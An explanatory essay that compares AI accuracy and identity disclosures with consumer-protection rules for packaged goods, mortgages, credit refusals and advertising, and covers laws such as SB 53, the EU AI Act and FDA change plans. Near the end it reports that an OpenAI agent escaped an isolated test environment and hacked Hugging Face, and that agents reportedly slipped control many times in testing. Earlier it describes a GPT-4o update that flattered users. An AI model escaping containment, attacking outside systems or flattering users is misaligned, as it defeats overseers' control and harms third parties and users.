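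|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

On one try, Opus 5.5 trails Astra by less than 7 points. When every answer has to be right, it trails by 29.

Some drop is inevitable, because each of the 16 tries is a chance to fail. If Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 right only 0.978¹⁶, or 70 percent, of the time. It does much better because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Four tries at a question raise Astra's chance of at least one right answer only from 97.8 to 97.9 percent, but raise Flash-Lite's from 68.7 to 83.6 percent. Asking the same model again is therefore a reasonable safeguard with a weak model but nearly useless with the strongest one.

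Small changes to a question also had unpredictable effects. When one of the top 12 models failed a question in a family, it usually failed only one of the four. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant and mostly got the other three right. Reasoning effort mattered too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all 16 answers right 35 percent of the time at low effort and 68 percent at its highest, so a score reported without the effort setting could reflect either level of performance.

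Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, so these scores are not failure rates for everyday use. The questions are also harder for people than the title suggests. People working alone with pen and paper answered 91 percent of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed those that fewer than three out of four people solved. None of them had to answer 16 times in a row, and many people would probably do badly at that too.

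The results also depend on what counts as a failure. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals to answer as failures, which is reasonable for harmless questions. Without its refusals, Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4 percent instead of 63.0. Weight inspectors face a similar problem with the liquid in a package of chicken. Some state inspectors may subtract it as packaging, but the Department of Agriculture treats it as part of the meat. An AI label would need one rule on refusals that applies to every seller.

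### Inspecting a claimed success rate

An inspector could check an AI label much as they would check the net weight on a bag of flour. The lot would be the answers that one version of a model, at fixed settings, gives to a defined pool of requests. Each package would be one answer, scored right or wrong.

Suppose a model card states that a model handles billing questions correctly 90 percent of the time. If *p* is the claimed rate and *n* is the number of independent runs, the standard error is

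√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 100 runs at a claimed success rate of 90 percent, the standard error is 3 percentage points. A model that answers 86 of the 100 correctly is 4 points low, or 1.3 standard errors. The inspector should pass it, because a model with a true rate of 90 percent would score that low about one time in eight. If the model answers 344 of 400 correctly, its success rate is still 86 percent, but the standard error is 1.5 points and the shortfall is 2.7 standard errors. The inspector should then fail it, because a model with a true rate of 90 percent would score that low less than 1 percent of the time.

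| Runs | Correct | Standard error | Shortfall in standard errors | Result | Chance of failing a model whose true rate is 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86 | 3 points | 1.3 | Pass | About 1 in 4 |
| 400 | 344 | 1.5 points | 2.7 | Fail | About 7 in 10 |
| 1,600 | 1,376 | 0.75 points | 5.3 | Fail | Over 99% |

Passing a small inspection is weak evidence that a label is accurate. A seller whose model succeeds 86 percent of the time could claim 90 percent and pass a 100-run check about three times in four. Food inspectors rely on small samples because weighing takes time and they often have to open the packages. A billing question usually costs very little to run, so someone inspecting a model could ask it thousands, making it much harder for dishonest sellers to overstate its success rate. Long tasks, such as writing a large program, would be more expensive to check.

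The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and Kelly and colleagues' results show how this assumption can fail. Suppose the inspector had drawn only 100 questions from the pool and asked each one four times. If the model always repeated its answer, right or wrong, the extra runs would add no information. The 344 correct answers would amount to 86 out of 100, and the model should pass. Strong models come close to repeating their answers every time, so an inspector should ask many different questions once each, in separate conversations.

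The seller must also state which settings and kinds of request its figure covers. A customer who adds confusing instructions may get worse results than the labeled figure, just as flour left in a dry pantry loses weight. It would be unfair to fail the seller in either case.

### Failures that an average hides

A packer can offset an underweight bag with an overweight one when the requirement applies to the average. This does not work for a model's answers, because an answer to one customer cannot be more than correct and so cannot make up for a wrong answer to another. Similarly, NIST exempts packages labeled by count with 50 items or fewer, such as egg cartons, from the average requirement because they can easily hold too few items but seldom too many.

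A success rate also counts all failures equally. Billing software that is wrong once in a hundred times might misstate a total by two cents or show one customer another's address and payment history. Weight rules deal with severity by limiting the error allowed in each package, and an AI label could have a similar limit. For billing, the rule could be that no sampled answer may misstate a bill by more than, say, $50. Other failures would need a list of outcomes that no sample may contain, such as disclosing another customer's account.

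A sample that shows no severe failures may be too small to find them. If a model discloses private information once in 1,000 conversations, an inspector who runs 400 will see no disclosure about two times in three. Over 100,000 conversations a month, the same model would make about 100 disclosures. As a rule of thumb, if *n* runs produce no failures, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 clean runs, and ruling out one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. Food inspectors can tolerate rare failures because a badly underfilled bag costs someone a few cents. "No failures found" could describe 50 runs or 50,000, so for rare failures that cause serious harm, a label should probably state the number of runs and the highest failure rate consistent with them.

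An average can also hide differences between groups of customers. Suppose software answers 95 percent of questions correctly in English and 70 percent in Spanish. If a fifth of the questions are in Spanish, the overall rate is 90 percent, and a label stating that rate is accurate but of little use to a Spanish speaker. Kelly and colleagues found a similar gap between kinds of task. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right on 97.5 percent of the families in mathematics and rule-following, but on only 69.9 percent of those that tested vision. The water company would want to know the second figure if its customers send photographs of their meters.

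### Whether a service runs the model it names

The packaging law requires labels to state a product's identity as well as its quantity, so a bag of flour that contains sawdust breaks the law whatever it weighs. Buyers of AI often have no easy way to check identity. Many companies host the same openly published model and sell access to it online, and each can alter it to save money or add features. A host may quantize the model, storing its weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. It may also fine-tune the model, add a hidden watermark to its output, or get a setting wrong.

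Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way for customers to detect such changes. The tester sends the same prompts to the online service and to a reference copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. One answer reveals little, because even the genuine model varies. The test therefore compares answers position by position, counts the matching tokens, and calculates

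average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same source match in 20 positions on average, but a reference answer and a service answer match in only 15. The result is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. The tester can then mix all the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and repeat the calculation many times to see how often chance produces a difference that large.

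In simulations with about ten answers for each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected an altered model 77 percent of the time. It could detect light fine-tuning on computer code even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. It was less effective at distinguishing closely related models and at detecting one mild form of quantization.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights Meta had released. At the 5 percent false-alarm rate used in the simulations, chance alone would flag only one or two. Some services were further from Meta's version than a different model would have been. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so a regulator, a journalist or a large customer could realistically run regular checks.

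The services have no doubt changed since then, and a different model is not always worse. A watermark may have no effect on accuracy. But the host knows what it has changed and the customer does not, which is the usual reason for requiring disclosure. Quantization is also unlike the moisture loss that federal rules excuse, because the host chooses to do it. A sensible identity label would name the model, its version, the company running it and any such changes.

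Testers can apply the method to closed models, whose weights only the developer holds, by using the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for three "shadow APIs," services that resell access to well-known models. It combined Gao and colleagues' test with LLMmap, a tool that tries to identify a model from its responses. At one service, answers sold as GPT-5 and as GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's on both a mathematics test and a science test, and LLMmap also pointed to a mismatch.

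A service could pass the test and still use a cheaper model for some requests, because the test covers only the prompts that the auditor sends and the host could serve the genuine model for those. *Real Money, Fake Models* therefore warns against treating a pass as a certificate. Food inspectors reduce a similar risk with unannounced visits, and AI auditors could do so by sending ordinary-looking requests through ordinary accounts.

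People outside the company can check a closed model in this way against its original release only if someone saved answers at the time. A regulator could require developers to deposit a set of reference answers with each version, along with the settings that produced them. An inspector could then tell whether a service still matched the model on its label, although lawful updates and secret substitutions would both fail the test.

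## Keeping disclosures current when loans and models change

A developer can lawfully replace a model the day after publishing its test results, leaving buyers with figures for a product they can no longer get. Loans can change too. The rate on an adjustable mortgage can rise years after the borrower signs, and a card company can cut a customer's credit limit at almost any time. The law requires the mortgage lender to disclose beforehand how the rate will change, and the card company to explain a cut afterwards, as lenders must when they refuse an application.

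### Disclosing how a rate will change

Nobody can calculate the true APR of an adjustable mortgage at signing because it depends on future interest rates, so the lender has to describe the rule that will set the rate. For a mortgage of more than a year on the borrower's main home, the regulation in the eCFR requires this description with the application form or before the borrower pays a nonrefundable fee, whichever comes first. The description must identify the index, usually a published market interest rate, and explain how the lender uses it to set the borrower's rate, typically by adding a fixed number of percentage points called the margin. The description must also cover how often the rate can change, any caps on the changes, and the notices the borrower will get.

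Suppose a 30-year mortgage starts at 5 percent and adjusts once a year to an index plus a margin of 2.5 points. The rate can rise by no more than 2 points a year and 6 points over the life of the loan. If the index is 5.5 percent after the first year, the formula gives 8 percent, but the yearly cap limits the new rate to 7 percent.

The lender must also give an example in dollars. It can show how 15 years of past index values would have affected payments on a $10,000 loan, or it can give the highest rate and payment possible on a loan of that size. Lenders originally had to show the history, and the Federal Reserve added the alternative after Congress amended the law in 1996, according to the Federal Register. On the loan above, the payment per $10,000 starts at $53.68 a month and could reach $93.44 in the fourth year, at a rate of 11 percent. Someone borrowing $300,000 can multiply both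 figures by 30 and see that a payment of $1,610 might become $2,803. The maximum is probably the better warning, since 15 calm years would make a risky loan look safe.

The CFPB's *§ 1026.30 Limitation on rates* requires the contract for an adjustable-rate loan secured by a home to state a maximum rate that the borrower can easily work out on the day of signing. A ceiling of 6 points above an initial rate of 5 percent meets the rule, but a ceiling of 6 points above the prevailing market rate does not, because the borrower cannot know what the market rate will be. The rule applies even to loans whose rates the lender can change at its discretion, and the lender generally can't raise the ceiling without making a new loan.

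Finally, the eCFR's *§ 1026.20 Disclosure requirements regarding post-consummation events* requires the lender to send the borrower a first notice 210 to 240 days before the first payment at a new rate is due. If the lender doesn't know the new rate that early, it can give an estimate labeled as one. The notice must also list the borrower's options, which include refinancing, selling the home, and asking the lender to change the terms or accept reduced payments for a time. Before later adjustments that change the payment, the borrower generally gets 60 to 120 days' notice, with a table comparing the old and new rates and payments.

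These details could change because the CFPB is starting a broad review of its mortgage disclosure rules to reduce lenders' costs, according to Law360's *CFPB Calls For Input On Mortgage Rule Changes To Cut Costs*.

### Explaining a refusal

Applicants cannot check a lender's decision against a public index, and most lenders keep their scoring formulas secret. Two laws from the 1970s therefore require lenders to explain decisions that go against applicants.

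The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to lenders, landlords, employers, insurers and anyone else who turns a person down partly because of a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. If a credit score played a part, their notice to the person must give the score and the key factors that lowered it, generally no more than four. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies only to creditors, but it covers refusals that involve no consumer report. The creditor must give the specific principal reasons for its decision, or tell the applicant how to get them. It must do the same when it closes an existing account or worsens its terms, unless it makes the same change to a whole class of accounts.

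According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), when a lender refuses an applicant after reviewing their rental history, the applicant's rights depend on how the lender got the record. If it came in a report from a screening company, the credit-reporting law applies. If the applicant supplied it, that law's notice about reports isn't required, but the lender still has to give its reasons for the refusal.

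Neither law has an exception for software. Many lenders rely on a sample form with a checklist of common reasons for refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB said that a lender using AI could not tick the nearest reason on the list if the model had used something else. If an algorithm turned someone down because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that the profession affected future earnings. If a card company cut a customer's limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The lender had to name the factor but did not have to explain why it predicted repayment. A 2022 circular had already established that lenders could not escape the duty by using models too complicated for them to understand.

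Naming the factor behind a refusal can be difficult. Suppose a model approves only people who have both low card balances and a long time in their current job, and it refuses someone who has neither. A lender that tests the factors one at a time will find that improving either one alone would not have changed the result, so it will identify neither as a reason, though both are. When a model uses hundreds of variables, different methods of assigning responsibility can produce different lists of reasons. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* argues that refusal notices were not designed for such models and often fail to tell people what they could do differently.

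A refusal notice also describes only the model that made the decision. Suppose a lender refuses someone in March because of high card balances. The applicant pays them down by June, but the lender has meanwhile switched to a model that gives more weight to time in the job, and it refuses again. The March notice was accurate, but following it did not get the applicant the loan. The law does not require the lender to warn applicants that its model is about to change, so they get nothing like the seven months' notice that mortgage borrowers get.

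#### What happened to the guidance

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. The same notice withdrew 67 documents in total. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the agency did not question the content of any of them in the notice. It said its policy was now to avoid issuing guidance, and that it might reinstate some documents after a review.

The duty to give reasons survived the withdrawal of the 2023 circular because it comes from the statute and its implementing rule, Regulation B. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe the factors the creditor actually considered. The circular stated that it imposed no legal requirements. But lenders no longer have its worked examples, and a lender that writes "insufficient income" on a refusal based on profession now has a little more room to defend that reason.

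The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2026), the new rule mainly covers disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. Refusal notices are not a main subject, but under the rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not create liability for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking policy hurts one group more than another. The 2023 circular had described refusal notices partly as a tool for finding discrimination. If a notice reveals that a model relied on a factor that mostly screens out one group, the applicant is now less able to use that fact under the Act.

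In November 2026 the advocacy group Better Markets said that AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, ignored the risk of algorithms denying credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The CFPB's own position is harder to establish. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, wrote that the agency had restated the duty in Circular 2026-03 in May 2026. The description closely matches the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, also from May, so this may be a mix-up.

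### How a model changes after release

The water company's billing assistant could change in at least four ways after the company starts using it:

- The developer trains the model further and puts the new weights behind the same name.
- The developer or the water company rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
- One of them connects the model to a new tool, such as web search or the power to issue refunds.
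- The water company customises the model by fine-tuning it on past customer emails or giving it a new set of documents to consult.

No single party sees all four. The water company may never learn that the model's weights have changed, and the developer may know nothing about the company's documents. The customer asking about a bill sees none of them. Many developers let businesses choose either a dated version of a model, whose weights stay the same until the developer retires it, or a general name that always points to the latest version. People who use a chat app usually get whichever version the developer is running that day.

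In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In less than a week, users had talked to several different versions of the product under the same name.

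OpenAI's explanation shows how such a change can get through testing. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened other signals that limited flattery. The update did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks did not include a test for flattery, and OpenAI shipped the update. It expected the change to be subtle, so it made no special announcement.

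Changes can also cause trouble without making a model worse overall. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which shared a name. On a test of whether numbers were prime, the score fell from 84 to 51 percent. The share of its computer code that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version had started wrapping the code in formatting marks. A programmer could easily delete those marks, but software that ran the code automatically would fail. Critics replied that the study had measured a change in behaviour more than a loss of ability. That is a fair objection to the claim that GPT-4 got worse, but businesses whose software relies on a model need to know about changes in its behaviour too.

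These models are several generations old, so the size of the changes is weak evidence about current ones. But the comparison shows that a label from March could be badly wrong by June.

### When a change requires a new disclosure

Developers make many small changes to their models, and few people would read a new report after each one, so the laws require a new report only when a change is large enough. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for "a substantially modified version" of a frontier model but does not define the phrase. Instead, according to the text in AGORA, a large developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

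Letting each developer decide which model updates require a new report resembles letting each lender decide when a rate increase is large enough to mention. Developers must publish their criterion and follow it, but one could base it on added computing power and another on test scores, so the same update might require a report at one company and not at the other.

Smaller frontier developers have even more freedom. They need no framework, so they never have to state what they take the phrase to mean.

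The wording also seems to leave out some important changes. It refers to a version of the model, so a company could reasonably conclude that rewriting the system prompt or adding a tool doesn't count as modifying the model. Yet giving a billing assistant the power to issue refunds may matter more to the water company than another month of training.

Even when an update triggers a report, the report may not show what changed. If SB 53 had applied to the GPT-4o update, the release date would probably have been the only one of the seven required facts to change, since the flattering version had the same website, languages, outputs and intended uses. The four required summaries cover catastrophic risks, so flattery would be unlikely to appear in them.

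Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment (the check, before sale, that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification." This is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented do not count. From December 2027, Article 13 requires instructions for use that list these planned changes to the system and its performance. This requirement, the closest equivalent in AI law to the disclosure for an adjustable mortgage, means that a bank buying credit-scoring software would learn about the changes before the purchase.

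Unlike the three state laws, the EU rule also applies to deployers. A bank that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act and takes on the provider's duties, including supplying the instructions for use.

The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date, so there is less need to decide when an old model has become a new one. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that its own provider trains further normally counts as the same model. An outside company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that the original training took. That test is easy to apply but crude, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

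#### Approving changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for medical devices. A significant change to a device can require a new FDA submission, and improving an AI program often means retraining it, so makers of medical software could face a choice between improving a program and avoiding another submission. In 2022 Congress let the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission each time.

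The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, calls for three parts:

1. a description of the planned changes
2. a protocol for making and testing them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass and how the update will reach users
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the maker will control the risks

For example, the maker of software that detects broken bones in X-rays might plan to retrain it each year on more images and extend it to new brands of scanner. The protocol could require each new version to find at least 92 percent of fractures in a set of images kept out of training, and to do no worse than the old version for patients over 70. If the new version finds only 90 percent, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The maker also needs a new submission if it wants the software to detect tumours.

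The approved plan permits a range of versions, much as a mortgage contract permits a range of rates. To warn users, the FDA recommends that the label disclose that the device has an approved plan and that updates may change its performance. The law also lets the agency require updated labels as the device changes and a notice if it stops working as planned.

This works partly because the X-ray software has one job, and doctors can establish whether a bone was broken. A general-purpose model may answer tax questions, write software and comfort someone who is grieving. A plan covering all of that would be either enormous or vague. A plan for the water company's billing assistant would be much more manageable, which is a reason to ask for change plans for each product rather than for the underlying model. The FDA also reviews the plan before anyone relies on it, and none of the three state AI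 laws gives an agency that power.

### Which limits could a developer state?

The mortgage disclosure depends on an index, a cap and a notice, and these carry over to AI unequally.

The index is the part of adjustable-rate mortgage disclosure that applies least well to AI. A borrower can look up a market interest rate and calculate what the lender will charge next year, but no published figure determines how a developer will change a model. Those changes depend on the company's research, costs, competitors and user complaints. An AI model is more like a loan whose rate the lender can change at will. Mortgage rules require a rate ceiling for those loans too, and it is the borrower's main protection.

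Some ceilings for AI would be easy to state, because they depend only on the developer's own decisions.

| Limit | What determines it | Could the developer state it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| How long an old version stays available | The developer's decision | Yes |
| Tools and data the model will not get without the customer's consent | The developer's decision | Yes |
| Highest error rate on a defined test | A test before each release | Yes, if the developer holds back versions that fail |
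| Highest rate of a rare, serious failure | Many thousands of test runs | Only for the kinds of request tested |
| Behaviour that nobody has thought to test | Unknown | No |

The third row is the most useful to the water company. Suppose a developer promises that no update will get more than 4 percent of a defined set of billing questions wrong, and tests each new version on 3,000 fresh questions of the same kind. Four percent of 3,000 is 120 errors, but the developer should release only versions that make about 100 or fewer, to leave room for chance.

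The mortgage rules also show how such a promise could go wrong. A promise that the model will always be as good as the leading models resembles a ceiling of 6 points above the market rate, because the customer can't tell at signing what it amounts to. A promise that no update will be more than one point worse than the version before resembles a yearly cap with no lifetime cap, because five updates could take a model from 97 percent correct to 92 without breaking the promise. The developer would need to measure the limit from the version the customer originally bought.

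When the mortgage formula gives 12 percent and the ceiling is 11, the lender charges 11. A developer can't lower a model's error rate to a stated limit in the same way. It can only measure the rate, and then release the update or hold it back. If the test missed something, the customer finds out when the bills are wrong. The limit is therefore closer to a warranty, and it protects the customer much better if they can go back to the old version or get a refund.

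A developer can also set limits only on what it measures. Before April 2025, OpenAI could have published honest limits on errors in mathematics, coding and factual questions, and the flattering version of GPT-4o might still have met them all. This is probably the strongest objection to treating a model like an adjustable loan. A mortgage changes mainly in its rate and payment, which the law covers, but a model can change in ways that nobody thought to disclose.

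Of the loan rules, advance notice would transfer best to AI models. A developer knows when it will release an update, and it can usually keep the old version running for a while. Sixty days would give the water company time to try the new version on last month's questions and, if necessary, look for another supplier. The rule would need an exception for urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering model, when the developer could give notice on the day of the change.

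Something like the refusal notice is the better precedent for changes that nobody foresaw. Each answer or decision could carry a record of the exact version and system prompt behind it. When a customer disputes a bill, the water company could then check whether the assistant had changed the week before. A lender could keep the same record for each refusal, so that an applicant who followed the advice in March would at least learn that a different model had made the decision in June.

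## How false disclosures are found and punished

A record of which model made a decision helps a rejected applicant only if someone can demand to see it and act on it. Borrowers have long been able to sue over a wrong APR under the Truth in Lending Act, and federal examiners check banks' files for such errors. California and Illinois leave enforcement of their frontier AI laws to the state attorney general, so a customer who finds a false statement in a transparency report can complain about it but cannot sue under those laws.

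### Why a borrower can sue over a small error

Suppose a lender prints an APR of 12 percent on a $1,000 loan repaid in 12 monthly payments of $90, when the true APR is 14.45 percent. At 12 percent the payments would be $88.85, so the borrower pays about $14 more over the year than the printed rate implies. Few lawyers would take a case worth $14, and the borrower might be unable to prove that a correct form would have changed anything.

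Congress dealt with both problems through statutory damages, which the law fixes in advance and a borrower can recover without proving a loss. Under the 1968 Act, these were twice the finance charge, with a minimum of $100 and a maximum of $1,000, and a lender that lost also paid the borrower's legal costs. On this loan the borrower would have collected $160. The borrower does not have to show that they read the form or relied on it, although most courts require reliance for actual damages, which compensate for a loss. The limits now vary with the type of credit, and for a loan secured by a home they are $400 and $4,000. In a class action, statutory damages cannot exceed $1 million or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less.

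Borrowers' lawyers filed thousands of suits in the 1970s, many over technical mistakes that had misled nobody. In 1980 Congress simplified the required form and limited statutory damages mainly to errors in the more important items, such as the finance charge and the APR. A lender is not liable for an unintentional mistake, such as a programming error, if it had procedures to prevent such mistakes. It also avoids liability if it tells the borrower and corrects the account within 60 days of discovering an error, and before the borrower sues or complains in writing.

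Such cases have been harder to bring in federal court since 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* that a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete harm, even if Congress has set damages for the violation. A borrower who was not harmed by the wrong figure may have to sue in state court instead.

Most people never check an APR, so private suits would miss many errors. Bank regulators and the CFPB therefore examine the lenders they supervise, and an examiner can recompute the rates in a sample of loan files. If the examiner finds a consistent pattern of understated rates, the agency generally must order the lender to refund the difference to the affected borrowers.

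Borrowers and examiners can prove that a loan's stated APR is wrong by recalculating it from the contract. Nobody can calculate an AI system's accuracy from a contract, so the test in advertising law for a claim like "98 percent accurate" is what evidence the seller had at the time.

### Evidence before advertising

The FTC set out its deception standard in a 1983 policy statement. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that any particular buyer lost money.

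Under a 1984 statement on substantiation, an advertiser must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company that says tests prove its claim must have those tests. If the advertisement mentions no particular evidence, the amount required depends on factors such as the type of product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. Even a true claim breaks the rule if the company had no reasonable basis when it made it, because buyers assume that someone has checked.

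The FTC applied this standard to AI accuracy in its 2025 case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the detector as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said that independent testing found it was right about 53 percent of the time on general-purpose text, and that the company had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing.

Suppose a teacher runs 100 essays through the detector, 10 of them written by AI, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. At 98 percent accuracy, it would flag about 12 essays, 10 of them written by AI. At 53 percent, it would flag about 48, only 5 of them written by AI, so the teacher would accuse about 42 or 43 innocent students. This difference helps explain why the FTC considered the accuracy figure material.

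The order bars Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. It does not impose a fine. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited the FTC's power to recover money in court, a company's first false advertising claim often leads to an order like this one. If the company breaks the order, it can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

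In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a statement that the model has made up. The state attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

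Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about known limitations and about uses that could harm patients. The requirement to explain metrics is the most relevant to AI labels, because a hospital cannot evaluate a rate of "severe" errors until it knows who decides which errors are severe and how many summaries were checked.

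The number would also have been very hard to support. By the rule of thumb for rare failures, supporting it would take about 300,000 checks with no such error. A clinician who spent five minutes on each summary would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 working years. Pieces may have had a faster method, but a hospital would want the company to explain it.

Regulators pursued Workado and Pieces over accuracy figures the companies had published. Neither agreement requires other sellers to state an accuracy rate, so a cautious competitor could call its software "industry-leading," which regulators usually treat as harmless boasting. Requiring sellers to substantiate their figures makes the published ones more reliable, but it may lead fewer sellers to publish any.

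### What SB 53 forbids a developer to say

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The ban does not cover claims about ordinary accuracy, so a false claim about billing errors would fall under the FTC Act and state consumer law.

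The bill's text, as AGORA reproduces it, exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances." Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot help a novice make a nerve agent, and six months later outside testers with better prompts show that it can. The statement was probably lawful if the developer had tested the model carefully by the standards of the time, but not if its own staff had already obtained the dangerous answer.

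Advertising law is stricter, since an advertiser's sincerity is no defense in an FTC case. The exception is understandable for judgments about rare disasters, where the science is unsettled and an honest company can be wrong. But it means the attorney general will often have to find out what the developer knew, which the published report will not show.

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it makes a prohibited statement, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. For the smallest large developers, with revenue just over $500 million, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on prohibited statements, but SB 53 sets no penalty for those that break it.

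Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A borrower's suit can recover twice the finance charge, but a similar private suit would be difficult to design here because a false statement about catastrophic risk is not attached to one person's transaction. For someone who never bought the model, there is no obvious equivalent of the finance charge on which to base damages.

Punishing a company that breaks its own framework gives voluntary promises legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to keep those promises vague. A developer that promises "50 hours of expert testing for biological risks" breaks its promise if it stops at 40, while one that promises "appropriate testing" would be much harder to catch doing too little.

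SB 53 relies on employees to supply some of the missing information. A frontier developer may not retaliate against staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting, with reasonable cause, a violation of the law or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general or a federal authority, among others. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share the reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them.

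If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to the employer's action, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. This is the part of SB 53 that most resembles Truth in Lending, because it lets a person with a reason to act sue and recover legal fees if they win. But SB 53 protects only a small group of employees. A salesperson who notices that the company's published test results are false would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

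### The lawsuits of 2026

State officials brought two large cases against OpenAI in 2026, and both rely on broad consumer or nuisance law.

Florida sued first, on 1 June, naming OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state alleges that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal warnings, according to the Associated Press (2026). Advertising is central to the case. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that OpenAI ran LinkedIn advertisements telling parents that ChatGPT had built-in, always-on protections for teenagers. The first footnote in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), attached to an opening statement that reads only "Not so," cites OpenAI's page about parental controls.

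The complaint also quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission, which would be difficult to prove false because people can disagree about what it commits the company to. A claim that protections are always on is much easier to test, since an investigator can open a teenager's account and see whether they work. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) records that Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September.

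California's case grew out of an incident in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). His office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law.

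California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). It alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General's Office announced the case in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which said the company had misled and endangered the public.

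OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The Unfair Competition Law has some advantages over SB 53 for a prosecutor. It covers misleading business practices in general, so the state does not have to connect each statement to a catastrophic risk. It also allows broader remedies. Boone reports that Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, which could cost the company far more than $1 million.

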